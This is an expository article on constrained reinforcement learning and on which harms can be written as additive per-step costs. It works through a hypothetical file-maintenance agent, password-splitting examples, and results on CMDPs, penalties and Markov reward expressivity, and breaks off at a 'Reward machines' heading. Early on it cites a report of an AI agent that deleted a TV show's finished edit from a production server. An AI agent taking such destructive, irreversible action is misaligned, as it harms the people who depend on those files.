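# Which harms can be written as additive per-step costs and which cannot

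## How constrained reinforcement learning and reward models represent harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. Each action changes its surroundings and earns it a number, the reward, and the agent learns to maximize the total. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number at every step, the cost, and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward while keeping the total cost under a limit. The cost represents harm. The designers decide which events count as harmful and what cost to assign to each, and the agent works only with the resulting numbers.

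The mathematics of constrained reinforcement learning is older than its use in AI safety, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book is still the standard reference. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, which means learning by trial without doing damage along the way. Researchers have since applied the approach to agents built on language models, and the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a common way to model safety at the planning stage.

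### An agent that looks after files

Suppose a company has an AI agent maintain its files by tidying folders, removing duplicates, answering requests for documents and correcting records. The agent can do harm by slowing a server while people are trying to work, or by deleting a file that has no backup. It can disclose one of two fragments that reveal a secret only when combined, such as the two halves of a password. It can also edit a file without its owner's consent. As an example of deletion, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.

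The usual model for a job like this is a Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as which files exist, how busy the server is, and which night it is. An *action* is what the agent does next. Transition probabilities give the odds of each next state, given the current state and action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns to each state either one action or the odds of each action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that the agent passes through. One policy can produce many trajectories, because both the policy and the world may involve chance. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number of at most 1 that multiplies a reward or cost once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.8, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.64.

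A state is Markov if the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Whether this holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the server performs badly tonight because nobody has restarted it for a month, a state that records only tonight's load is not Markov. Adding the date of the last restart may make it Markov.

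### The formula

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, adds a cost function and a limit *d* to this model. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Here π is the policy, rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over all trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. Presentations differ slightly. For example, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang et al., 2026) fixes the number of steps and omits discounting, which simplifies the arithmetic.

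Let the file agent work for three nights. On each night it has one job, and it can do the job fast or gently. The fast way earns a reward of 3 and slows the server, at a cost of 1. The gentle way earns 1 and costs nothing. The company sets *d* at 1.5 and does not discount. On the trajectory fast, gentle, fast, the agent collects 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 in reward and runs up 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 in cost. For whole policies the averages look like this:

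| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle every night | 3 | 0 | yes |
| Fast on one fixed night | 5 | 1 | yes |
| Fast on two fixed nights | 7 | 2 | no |
| Fast every night | 9 | 3 | no |
| Toss a coin every night | 6 | 1.5 | yes |

Each fast night adds 2 to the reward and 1 to the cost, so a policy with an average cost of 1.5 can earn at most 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6. The coin-flip policy earns 6, while a deterministic policy can have only one fast night and earns at most 5.

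Discounting the cost changes which policies meet the company's limit. With γ = 0.8, slowing the server on the first two nights costs 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, which is over the limit. Slowing it on the last two costs 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, which is within the limit, although the staff still lose two nights. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also notes that discounting penalises later violations less. There may be good reasons to count later financial losses for less, but it is harder to see why a password leak should matter less because it happens later.

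### Three assumptions in one line

The constraint in that formula looks like one condition, but it combines three separate assumptions.

One assumption is that the cost is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The harm from a slow server fits this assumption because it can be quantified from the current load. But whether an edit to someone's file wrongs the owner depends on whether the owner agreed to it, perhaps days before, and the step itself can look identical in both cases. If the state includes a record of who has consented to what, the cost is Markov again. Whether a harm's cost is Markov can therefore depend on what information the designer includes in the state. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds up step-by-step safety costs over the workflow of a language-model agent. It includes the user's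 request and all the accumulated outputs in the state, so its cost function can depend on much of the past.

Another assumption is that the harm of a trajectory is the sum of the costs of its steps. If staff lose an hour on every slow night, three slow nights are three times as bad as one, and the sum is correct. The harm from leaking the two halves of the password isn't additive. If leaking the whole password does damage of 100 and leaking either half alone does none, a cost of 0 for each half gives the full leak a total cost of 0. A cost of 50 for each half gives the correct total when both leak, but it also assigns a cost of 50 to leaking only one half, which does no harm.

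The limit applies to an average over trajectories. The agent that tosses a coin every night slows the server on two or three nights in half of its runs, so the total cost of those runs is above 1.5. Another agent could toss a coin only on the first night and then work either fast or gently throughout. Its expected cost is also 1.5 and its expected reward is also 6, so the two agents rank equally under the formula, although half of the second agent's runs have a total cost of 3, compared with one in eight of the first agent's.

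*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which damage varies much more between episodes. At each step, the agent either takes an action that brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or stops. If expected damage must not exceed *c*, the best policy takes the action with probability *c*/(1 + *c*) each time. With *c* = 5, that probability is 5/6, so about a third of episodes end with more than 5 units of damage and roughly one in six with at least 10.

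*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) uses the example of a plant that must not overheat, and notes that a CMDP limits the expected cost over many episodes but does not rule out any single violation. The problem is worst where harm is rare and large because, as Pan and colleagues remark, a tiny probability times a huge cost can still be a small number. Suppose deleting the file without a backup has a cost of 1,000, on a scale where a slow night has a cost of 1. A limit of 1.5 on expected cost then permits the agent to delete the file in one run out of 667, if it does no other harm. A company that runs thousands of interchangeable jobs might accept that loss rate, but would probably see it differently if the file held the only copy of its accounts.

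*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) starts from a stricter definition, under which a system is safe only if it never enters an unsafe state. The CMDP can match this in one special case, when costs cannot be negative and *d* is zero, because an average total cost of zero then forces the total to be zero on every trajectory, except those with probability zero. With any limit above zero, a policy can satisfy the CMDP's constraint and still sometimes enter an unsafe state.

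The assumptions can also fail one at a time. Three edits without consent may well be exactly three times as bad as one, so the harm is additive, but the state may not record which edits lacked consent. People may agree on how much harm the deletion does, and the agent may be able to determine that amount from the current step, but the average may still be the wrong quantity to limit.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven commonly used constraints, only two of which limit an expected total cost. The others limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, the cost of each individual step, or the total cost on almost every trajectory, which matters for harms that build up. According to the survey, the expected total is popular because it has the same mathematical form as the expected reward. A weighted combination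 of the two is therefore also an expected reward, so existing algorithms still work. This is a good computational reason to use the expected total, but it is not evidence that harm adds up across steps.

### A limit is not a price

A designer could drop the limit and have the agent maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the exchange rate between the two. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single reward, but solving it may not recover the constrained solution, whatever the value of λ.

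In the three-night example, no exchange rate λ singles out the policies that the company wants. A fast night is worth 3 − λ and a gentle night 1. If λ is below 2, the agent works fast every night and breaks the limit. If λ is above 2, it never works fast and gives up half the reward it could have had within the limit. If λ is exactly 2, every policy scores 3, including the ones that break the limit. Working fast throughout gives 9 − 6, the coin gives 6 − 3, and working gently throughout gives 3 − 0.

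The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári covers the general case in a blog post (Szepesvári (2020), *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*) and calls the mistake the "scalarization fallacy". With a single reward, at least one best policy doesn't randomise, but with a constraint, all the best policies may have to. When they do, many policies tie for the highest combined reward even with the correct λ, and some of them break the limit. Szepesvári takes this to count against a narrow reading of Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. The result holds for a fixed set of states and actions.

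The best policy can also depend on where the agent was likely to start. Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right, and only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right stays there and earns 1 on each of two scores. An agent that starts on the left can stay, for 0 on both, or move right, for +1 on the main score and −1 on the other. The constraint is that the other score must average at least 0, which is a limit on a cost with the sign reversed. Write β for the probability of starting on the left and *p* for the probability of staying there. The constraint becomes

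$$(1-\beta) - \beta(1-p) \ge 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p \ge \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta}.$$

If β is at most 0.5, the agent may always move. It must stay one time in three at β = 0.6, two times in three at β = 0.75, and always at β = 1. At β = 0.6, randomising doubles the best possible main score, from 0.4 with a deterministic policy to 0.8.

It seems odd that an agent already on the left has to act according to how often it would have started somewhere else. Less harm from easy starts leaves room under the limit for more harm from hard ones. If most of the file agent's runs begin in offices with idle servers, a limit on average slowdown lets it cause a large slowdown in the one office whose server is struggling. The company may accept this, but the people in that office probably wouldn't.

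With *n* constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most *n* states, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proved a similar result for problems with infinitely many states. In the three-night example, the agent can work fast on the first night, toss a coin on the second and work gently on the third. Some engineers will dislike even one coin toss, since it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the outcome. But banning randomness makes the problem computationally harder. When policies may randomise, the problem with a common discount factor reduces to a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

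Practical algorithms usually adjust λ during training. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that maximises the reward minus λ times the excess of the cost over *d*, while λ is adjusted to minimise the same quantity. λ therefore rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Unlike a fixed λ, a changing λ has its own problems. In the file example, λ would hover around 2 while the policy jumped between three fast nights and none. Szepesvári found this kind of oscillation in a one-state simulation when λ changed slowly and the policy quickly, as in most published algorithms of this type, but the policy settled when the speeds were reversed.

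Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off but not the level of harm. Suppose the company fixes λ at 2.5, and the agent never slows the server. If the value of fast work then rises from 3 to 4, the agent slows the server every night, even though the penalty hasn't changed. A limit of 1.5 would have held. Ramirez and colleagues also show that in non-convex problems, which include most neural networks, the constrained solution may not even be among the ties, so every fixed coefficient gives either too much harm or needlessly little. They also worry about accountability, because anyone can lower a coefficient and call it tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible decision.

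They accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and avoiding a slow server may be one. Under a limit, unlike a penalty, harm below the threshold doesn't count. If a fast night earned 3.01 and a gentle one 3, the best constrained policy would still slow the server on 1.5 nights on average, for a total gain of 0.015. A company that objects to every slow night would want a penalty for each one, perhaps together with a limit.

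### When people's judgements supply the numbers

Designers often cannot write the cost down, so they try to learn it from people, often with models that also add up per-step costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) describes the standard method. Annotators compare two trajectories and pick the one they prefer. The model gives each step a cost, adds up the discounted costs of each trajectory, and converts the difference between the two totals into the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other. Equal totals give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives the lower-cost trajectory about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the step costs to fit the annotators' choices. Reward models learned from comparisons often work the same way, except that the higher total is preferred. But the annotator has judged a whole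 trajectory, and may dislike it because of two steps that would each have been harmless alone. The model still has to divide that dislike into a separate cost for each step.

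## When the harm of a sequence equals the sum of its steps

Some harms can be written exactly as a sum of per-step costs, but others cannot, whatever costs a designer or a learning algorithm assigns. For a trajectory of two steps, a short calculation shows whether a harm can be written this way.

### A test for two steps

Write *h*(*a*, *b*) for the harm done when the agent takes action *a* first and *b* second. Choose two reference actions, *a*₀ and *b*₀, such as doing nothing on each occasion. The harm is a sum of step costs, *h*(*a*, *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*), exactly when

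$$h(a,b) + h(a_0,b_0) = h(a,b_0) + h(a_0,b)$$

for every choice of *a* and *b*.

To prove this, suppose first that the harm is a sum, *h*(*a*, *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*). Then both sides of the equation equal *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*) + *f*(*a*₀) + *g*(*b*₀). Conversely, suppose the equation holds, and define *f*(*a*) = *h*(*a*, *b*₀) and *g*(*b*) = *h*(*a*₀, *b*) − *h*(*a*₀, *b*₀). Their sum is *h*(*a*, *b*₀) + *h*(*a*₀, *b*) − *h*(*a*₀, *b*₀), which by the equation equals *h*(*a*, *b*). The argument works for any reference actions *a*₀ and *b*₀, so the designer can pick convenient ones.

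The left side minus the right side is the *interaction*, the part of the harm of two steps together that is not the sum of their separate harms. Here are three cases for the agent that looks after a company's files:

| Two steps | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the server on one night, then on the next | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Disclose one half of a password, then the other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
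| Scramble a document, then scramble it again | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

A cost of 1 per slow night gives the right total in every column. For the password, as before, step costs of zero miss all of the damage. For the document, the step costs add up to 20, but the damage is 10. The extra 10 counts toward the limit, so the agent has to give up useful work elsewhere.

The table makes the cost depend only on the action. But the state usually shows whether the document is already ruined, so the total will be correct if scrambling an intact document costs 10 and scrambling a ruined one costs 0. A message sent outside may leave no such trace, so the state in the password example must include a record of what the agent has already disclosed. Adding such records is the usual fix, and Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the smallest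 sufficient record for a broad class of preferences.

With more than two steps, the designer has to test every pair of steps under every possible setting of the others. For example, if a secret has three parts and is useless without all of them, any two parts have an interaction of zero while the third stays private, but an interaction of +10 once the third is revealed.

*f* and *g* can also differ under this test. A slow server might have a cost of 1 on an ordinary night and 5 on the night before payday, and the interaction would still be zero. But a CMDP uses the same cost function at every step, so the state would have to include the date.

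### Putting numbers on harm

The figures in the table assume that someone can say how much worse a leaked password is than a slow night. A ranking doesn't contain that information. The usual way to get it, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to ask about gambles, or *lotteries*, in which each trajectory comes about with some probability. Their theory puts four conditions on a person's preferences:

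- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B still does so when a coin toss may replace either of them with the same third outcome.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

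Preferences meet all four conditions exactly when each trajectory can be given a number, its utility *u*, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Only the zero point and the unit of *u* can be chosen freely. For example, a leaked password is as bad as ten slow nights if the company is indifferent between one certain slow night and a one-in-ten chance of the leak. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to a piece of syntax whose meaning is the preference it stands for, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

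So far only whole trajectories have numbers, not individual steps. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that a trivial way to assign numbers to steps is to make each step's reward the change in *u* that it causes. The rewards then add up to *u* by construction, for any preferences that meet the four conditions. But a step's reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, leaking the second half of the password has a cost of 10 if the first half has already leaked and 0 if it hasn't. Whether a harm is additive in the useful sense therefore depends on how much of the past we must know to calculate the step costs.

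### From whole trajectories to single steps

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add a condition they call *memorylessness*. If one of two possible futures from the same state is better than the other, it must stay better after any past that leads to that state.

An additive cost requires more than the ranking of futures being the same with and without a first step *e*. If the ranking is the same, the utilities with and without *e* can differ only in their zero point and unit. So the utility of *e* followed by a future τ is *r*(*e*) + *m*(*e*)*u*(τ), where *r* is a reward and *m* is a positive multiplier on everything that comes later.

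Suppose the agent can open a folder to the whole company, which does no harm in itself but triples the harm of any error in the next document posted there. Or it can keep the folder closed, which holds up a colleague at a cost of 1. It then posts a document with errors that cost 2 or one with errors that cost 3. The better document is the better choice either way, so memorylessness holds. If costs were additive, the step that costs less by itself, followed by the document that costs less by itself, would give the lowest total. Here the open folder and the better document cost 3 × 2 = 6, while the closed folder and the worse document cost 1 + 3 = 4. (A state that records who can open the folder would remove the problem.)

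To get an ordinary sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, *additivity*, which forces every multiplier to be 1. They admit that this condition is hard to interpret. Older theorems about sums are simpler, but they assume that any first step can be followed by any second step, whereas in a real environment some actions rule out others.

Bowling and colleagues use a different condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Write *e*·A for the step *e* followed by whatever the lottery A brings. For every step *e* and any lotteries A and B, the person must be indifferent between

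$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(e\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}B \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(e\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}A .$$

The condition is easiest to understand when γ is 1. A fair coin decides between A and B, and the step *e* has to go in front of one of them. The condition holds if the person doesn't care which one.

The additive formula follows quickly. Set the utility of the empty trajectory, in which nothing happens, to zero, and let *r*(*e*) be the utility of the single step *e*. Now let A be some trajectory τ and let B be the empty one. Indifference means that the two averages are equal. After multiplying both by 1 + γ,

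$$u(e\cdot\tau) + \gamma\cdot 0 = r(e) + \gamma\,u(\tau), \quad\text{so}\quad u(e\cdot\tau) = r(e) + \gamma\,u(\tau).$$

Applying the same formula to τ, and then repeatedly to what remains of it, gives *r*(*e*₁) + γ*r*(*e*₂) + γ²*r*(*e*₃) + …, the discounted sum from the CMDP. For a harm, the cost is −*r*.

With γ = 1, the condition is another form of the two-step test. For the password, it requires the company to be indifferent between two coin tosses. In the first, the agent discloses either both halves or neither. In the second, it discloses either one half or the other. The average harm is 5 for the first toss and 0 for the second, so a company that cares about the password won't be indifferent. A discount factor doesn't help, because each half alone does zero harm and the discounted sum is still zero instead of 10.

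Bowling and colleagues let γ vary by step, anywhere from 0 to 1. Setting γ = 0 after the agent scrambles a document gives the correct total, 10 + 0 × 10 = 10, but it also drops all later harm from the total, so leaking the password afterwards adds nothing. A zero discount is therefore right only for a step that leaves nothing else to harm.

Bowling and colleagues interpret these results as showing exactly when Sutton's reward hypothesis holds. On their reading, a goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of Markov rewards if and only if it satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and temporal γ-indifference. They also give an efficient algorithm that builds the reward from a person's comparisons. It uses only comparisons of single steps and of each step followed by itself, which is enough when the conditions hold. Someone has to check the conditions before relying on the algorithm,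 because it would never test the two halves of the password together and would give each a cost of zero.

### Which harms break which conditions

Completeness fails when people have no settled view of how two harms compare. A company may be unable to say whether exposing an employee's medical note is worse than losing a month of accounts, which is different from finding them equally bad. Any single cost function still has to rank them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this a general objection to the reward hypothesis, on the grounds that a reward function can encode only goals free of incomparability and incommensurability. Transitivity causes less trouble, since few people would defend ranking harm A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

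Continuity fails for a harm that no amount of benefit could offset at any probability. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) models such a harm as an infinitely bad outcome, and giving up continuity leads to rankings that put safety strictly above reward.

A limit on expected cost can violate independence even when the harm is additive. In the three nights of file work, gentle work throughout earns 3 at no cost, while fast work throughout earns 9 at a cost of 3. The limit is 1.5, so the company must prefer gentle work. If a coin toss decides whether the agent's choice counts or it has to work gently regardless, choosing gentle work still earns 3, but choosing fast work now earns 6 on average at an expected cost of 1.5, which is within the limit. The company now prefers fast work, although the coin toss changed both options in the same way. Bowling and colleagues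 use a similar example to argue that CMDPs do not always fit their notion of a goal. The example can be taken as a reason to reject either limits on averages or independence, but the harm from slow nights is still additive.

Memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference fail when an earlier step changes the value of a later one. γ-indifference fails this way in the password example and for most nonlinear functions of a running total.

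A less obvious failure comes from adding two harms that are each additive but have different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows this with an agent that values work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever is worth 3.20, so the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

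Memorylessness fails with the same numbers. Playing for one day and then working scores 3.20, while working straight away scores 3.00. Adding a day of play before both plans reverses the order, with the first now scoring 3.18 and the second 3.20. Pitis proves more generally that, under mild conditions, no single Markov reward can combine objectives whose discount factors may differ. This matters for a company that discounts later financial losses but not later leaks. The company can still give each harm its own discount factor and limit, since a CMDP doesn't require adding the harms together. But it then can't use the simple linear program that a common discount factor allows.

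Pitis also doubts that preferences over trajectories should satisfy conditions such as independence, because people often judge what happened by what could have happened instead. If this doubt is justified, the theory leaves out some harms even without assuming that harms add up across steps.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

The conditions above are about preferences over lotteries, which few designers write down. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start from three more direct ways to describe a task. The designer may name a set of acceptable policies, rank policies in a partial order, or rank trajectories of a fixed length in the same way. A reward function expresses the task if the total rewards respect the designer's description. For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues prove that there are environments and tasks for which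 no Markov reward expresses the task. The result for acceptable policies does not hold in every finite environment, although Abel and Ho restate it as if it did. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies.

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. This is a logical "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Suppose the file agent must store the two halves of a new password on two servers, North and South. Either server can hold either half, but if both halves are on the same server, one break-in exposes the password.

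Write *r*₁ for the reward for placing the first half and *r*₂ for the reward for placing the second, with any discount already included. The two safe arrangements have a combined total of

$$[r_1(N)+r_2(S)] + [r_1(S)+r_2(N)] = [r_1(N)+r_2(N)] + [r_1(S)+r_2(S)],$$

and the right side is the combined total of the two unsafe ones. If each safe arrangement scored higher than each unsafe one, the left side would be larger, so no reward can separate them. This is the two-step test again. The same argument works for costs. If both safe arrangements are to have a total cost of zero and no cost is negative, all four placements must have a cost of zero, and then the unsafe arrangements have a cost of zero too.

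Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't make this task expressible as a reward. To see how common such tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward expressed each set. In nearly every setting some sets could not be expressed, and there were more of these when the acceptable policies were less alike. Inexpressible tasks are evidently not isolated exceptions, but people don't choose tasks at random, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how often a harm that someone cares about will be inexpressible.

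A designer can run the same check on a small problem by solving a linear program, which finds a suitable reward if one exists. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, including the designer's list of policies, but with many states that list may be too long to write out.

### What "expressible" can mean

Rewards can still work for storing passwords, because the company only needs an agent that reliably uses one of the two safe arrangements, not one that is equally willing to use both. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. The reward is +1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. If expressing a goal only requires making the right policy optimal, the reward hypothesis is true for every goal of this type.

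Designing this reward requires already knowing the right policy, which leaves little to learn. The reward is also a poor guide to every other policy. Suppose the designer picks "first half on North, second on South", which scores 2. Putting both halves on one server gets one placement right and scores 0. The reverse arrangement is as safe as the designer's choice, but it scores −2 and comes last.

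Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use this kind of problem to justify a stricter standard, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. Training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must still lead the agent to a good policy when it misses the best one.

Very few rankings of policies can be produced by adding up per-step costs. With three yes-or-no choices, there are eight deterministic policies and 40,320 ways to rank them without ties. If each choice adds its own amount to the total, the ranking depends only on which answer is better at each choice (8 possibilities), the order of the three differences by size (6), and whether the largest difference exceeds the other two combined (2). That makes 96 rankings, or one in 420. Skalse and Abate prove that, outside a few degenerate cases, no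 single Markov reward ranks all policies the same way a constrained objective does.

Still, most designers don't need a complete ranking that tells them which of two disastrous policies is slightly worse. A reasonable compromise is to name a set of acceptable policies, and Abel and colleagues distinguish two versions of this. The stricter version requires all acceptable policies to tie for best, while the looser one requires only that each rank above every unacceptable policy.

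Suppose that disclosing neither half of the leaked password, or only one half, is acceptable, and disclosing both is not. No Markov reward makes the three acceptable policies tie for best, because the fourth policy, disclosing both halves, would then tie as well. But a cost of 1 per half gives totals of 0, 1, 1 and 2, which ranks the unacceptable policy last. Limiting the total of every trajectory to 1 would therefore allow exactly the acceptable ones, even though the harm itself has an interaction of +10. Limiting only the *expected* total to 1 would also let the agent disclose both halves with probability 1/2 and neither otherwise.

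In a CMDP, the costs have to measure the amount of harm in each trajectory correctly, as well as put the trajectories in the right order, because the limit applies to an average of those amounts. The designer can rescale the costs if they rescale the limit to match. Reward learning can use a score that orders trajectories correctly but spaces them wrongly, as long as nobody uses the score to weigh risks, which a limit on an expected total always requires.

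Whether a reward can express a task also depends on the environments where it has to work. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any one reward expressing it in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree-shaped environment, in which only one path leads to each state. Because the state reveals the whole past, a Markov reward can reproduce harms there that it couldn't reproduce elsewhere. But designing that reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would no longer induce the same behaviour in another one.

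Bowling and colleagues' conditions are stronger here because they concern preferences over histories and do not refer to the environment. Another counterexample from Abel and colleagues involves two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies lead to identical outcomes, so there is nothing to prefer. That reply is fair if the designer is right about which states the agent cannot reach. If the agent might reach the state after all, its behavior there matters, and a reward that fits only the expected environment may not guide that behavior.

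Which standard to use depends on how much the designer knows and can control. For a small, fixed task that someone can solve exactly and check, it may be enough that the costs pick out the right best policy. If the agent learns imperfectly, the costs must also rank correctly at least the policies that training is likely to produce. If it will work in unfamiliar places, the costs must remain correct there. A designer who can't meet the relevant standard may still be able to prevent the harm by forbidding some harmless behavior too. For example, if placing the first half of the password on South or the second on North has a cost, and the limit is zero, the password is safe but the company loses one harmless option.

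### Harms that pass

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest checking whether a designer can fix some parts of a trajectory and choose the rest without considering them, as is possible when a harm is additive. They warn that passing this check doesn't prove additivity. In the folder example, the better document is best whatever the agent did with the folder, and the closed folder is best whichever document follows, yet the interaction between the two isn't zero.

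Money spent on computing is an additive cost when the price per hour is fixed. The total bill is the sum of the hourly charges, and the best way to run tonight's job doesn't depend on what last night's job cost. With a bulk discount, the cost would no longer be additive, because the price of an hour would depend on how many hours the company had already bought.

The harm from staff waiting is also additive if each delay is short and people catch up in between. Two ten-minute delays then waste twenty minutes. If both fall on the afternoon before a deadline, the second may lead to a lost contract, which makes the total harm greater than the twenty minutes lost.

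Harms to different people are also often additive. If the agent gets two customers' addresses wrong, two letters get lost, and neither customer's loss depends on the other's. Adding the harms is much less reliable when both errors affect the same customer, who might forgive one lost letter but close the account after the second.

Some harms are additive only because the agent contributes little to them. The damage from air pollution need not be proportional to the total amount in the air, but one agent's electricity use changes that total so little that each extra unit of electricity does almost the same damage as the last. Assuming a fixed harm per unit is therefore accurate enough for one agent. A million such agents could change the total enough to make the same estimate wrong.

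## Harms that depend on what happened earlier

When the file agent sends out half of a password, the harm depends on whether the other half has already leaked, and the step can look identical either way. A harm is *history-dependent* when the same step does different amounts of harm depending on what happened earlier, so any cost calculated from the step alone will sometimes be wrong.

A harm can be delayed and still have a cost that depends only on the current state. Suppose the agent deletes a backup on Monday and the disk fails on Thursday. Thursday's state includes the fact that no backup exists, so a cost for "disk failure without a backup" is Markov. The delay does make learning harder, because the agent has to work out which of its actions since Monday led to the loss.

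To check whether a harm depends on earlier events that the state doesn't record, a designer can look for two histories that end in the same state but where the same continuation would do more harm after one than after the other. If no such pair exists, the state contains all the information needed to compute the cost.

### The whole history as the state

For any job with a last step, one repair always works. Let the state at each step be the entire history so far, *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁ and so on. Charge nothing until the last step *T*, and then charge the harm *h* of the whole trajectory τ:

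$$c_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad c_T = \gamma^{-T}\, h(\tau).$$

The factor γ⁻ᵀ cancels the discount, so the discounted total is exactly *h*(τ) on every trajectory. The cost is Markov because the state now contains everything it depends on. Setting each step's cost to the change in harm it causes, as Bowling and colleagues do with utility, gives the same total but spreads it over the job.

Any harm that a finite history settles can therefore be written as an additive cost. (A harm that depends on what would have happened otherwise is a different matter, since the history doesn't contain that.)

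But the whole history is usually too much to put in the state. With 10 states and 4 actions, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by up to 40, so a 20-step job can have about 10³². An agent will almost never meet the same long history twice, so it can't learn by repetition. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning. A practical memory keeps only the part of the past that affects the harm. The designer then has to decide how large that memory must be, who specifies it, and whether the agent can observe it.

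### A memory for a two-part secret

For the password, the memory needs only four values. Each cell below gives the new value and the cost of the step:

| Memory before the step | Agent sends half A | Agent sends half B | Agent sends both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing sent | A sent, 0 | B sent, 0 | Both sent, 10 |
| A sent | A sent, 0 | Both sent, 10 | Both sent, 10 |
| B sent | Both sent, 10 | B sent, 0 | Both sent, 10 |
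| Both sent | Both sent, 0 | Both sent, 0 | Both sent, 0 |

A device like this, with finitely many memory values and a fixed rule for moving between them, is a *finite automaton*. Adding its current value to the state is an example of *state augmentation*, which makes a history-dependent cost Markov by including a record of the past in the state. The undiscounted total is 10 on every trajectory that reveals both halves and 0 on all others. The two disclosures still have an interaction of +10, but the cost of the second disclosure can now include it.

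At least four values are needed, because for any two of them, some continuation costs 10 after one and nothing after the other. For example, sending B costs 10 if only A has been sent and nothing if only B has.

The memory grows exponentially with the number of secrets. With *n* unrelated pairs, each pair can be in any of four situations, so the automaton needs 4ⁿ states. Three pairs need 64 states and ten pairs need 1,048,576. If the environment has a thousand states, the augmented problem with ten pairs has about a billion.

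Ten pairs take only 20 bits to store, but a learner that treats every combination of their states as a separate case has to visit each one. Because the pairs are unrelated, their harms add up, so the designer can run ten four-state automata side by side and sum their costs. A neural network that receives the 20 bits as input may then apply what it learns about one pair to the others, but this isn't guaranteed.

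### Reward machines

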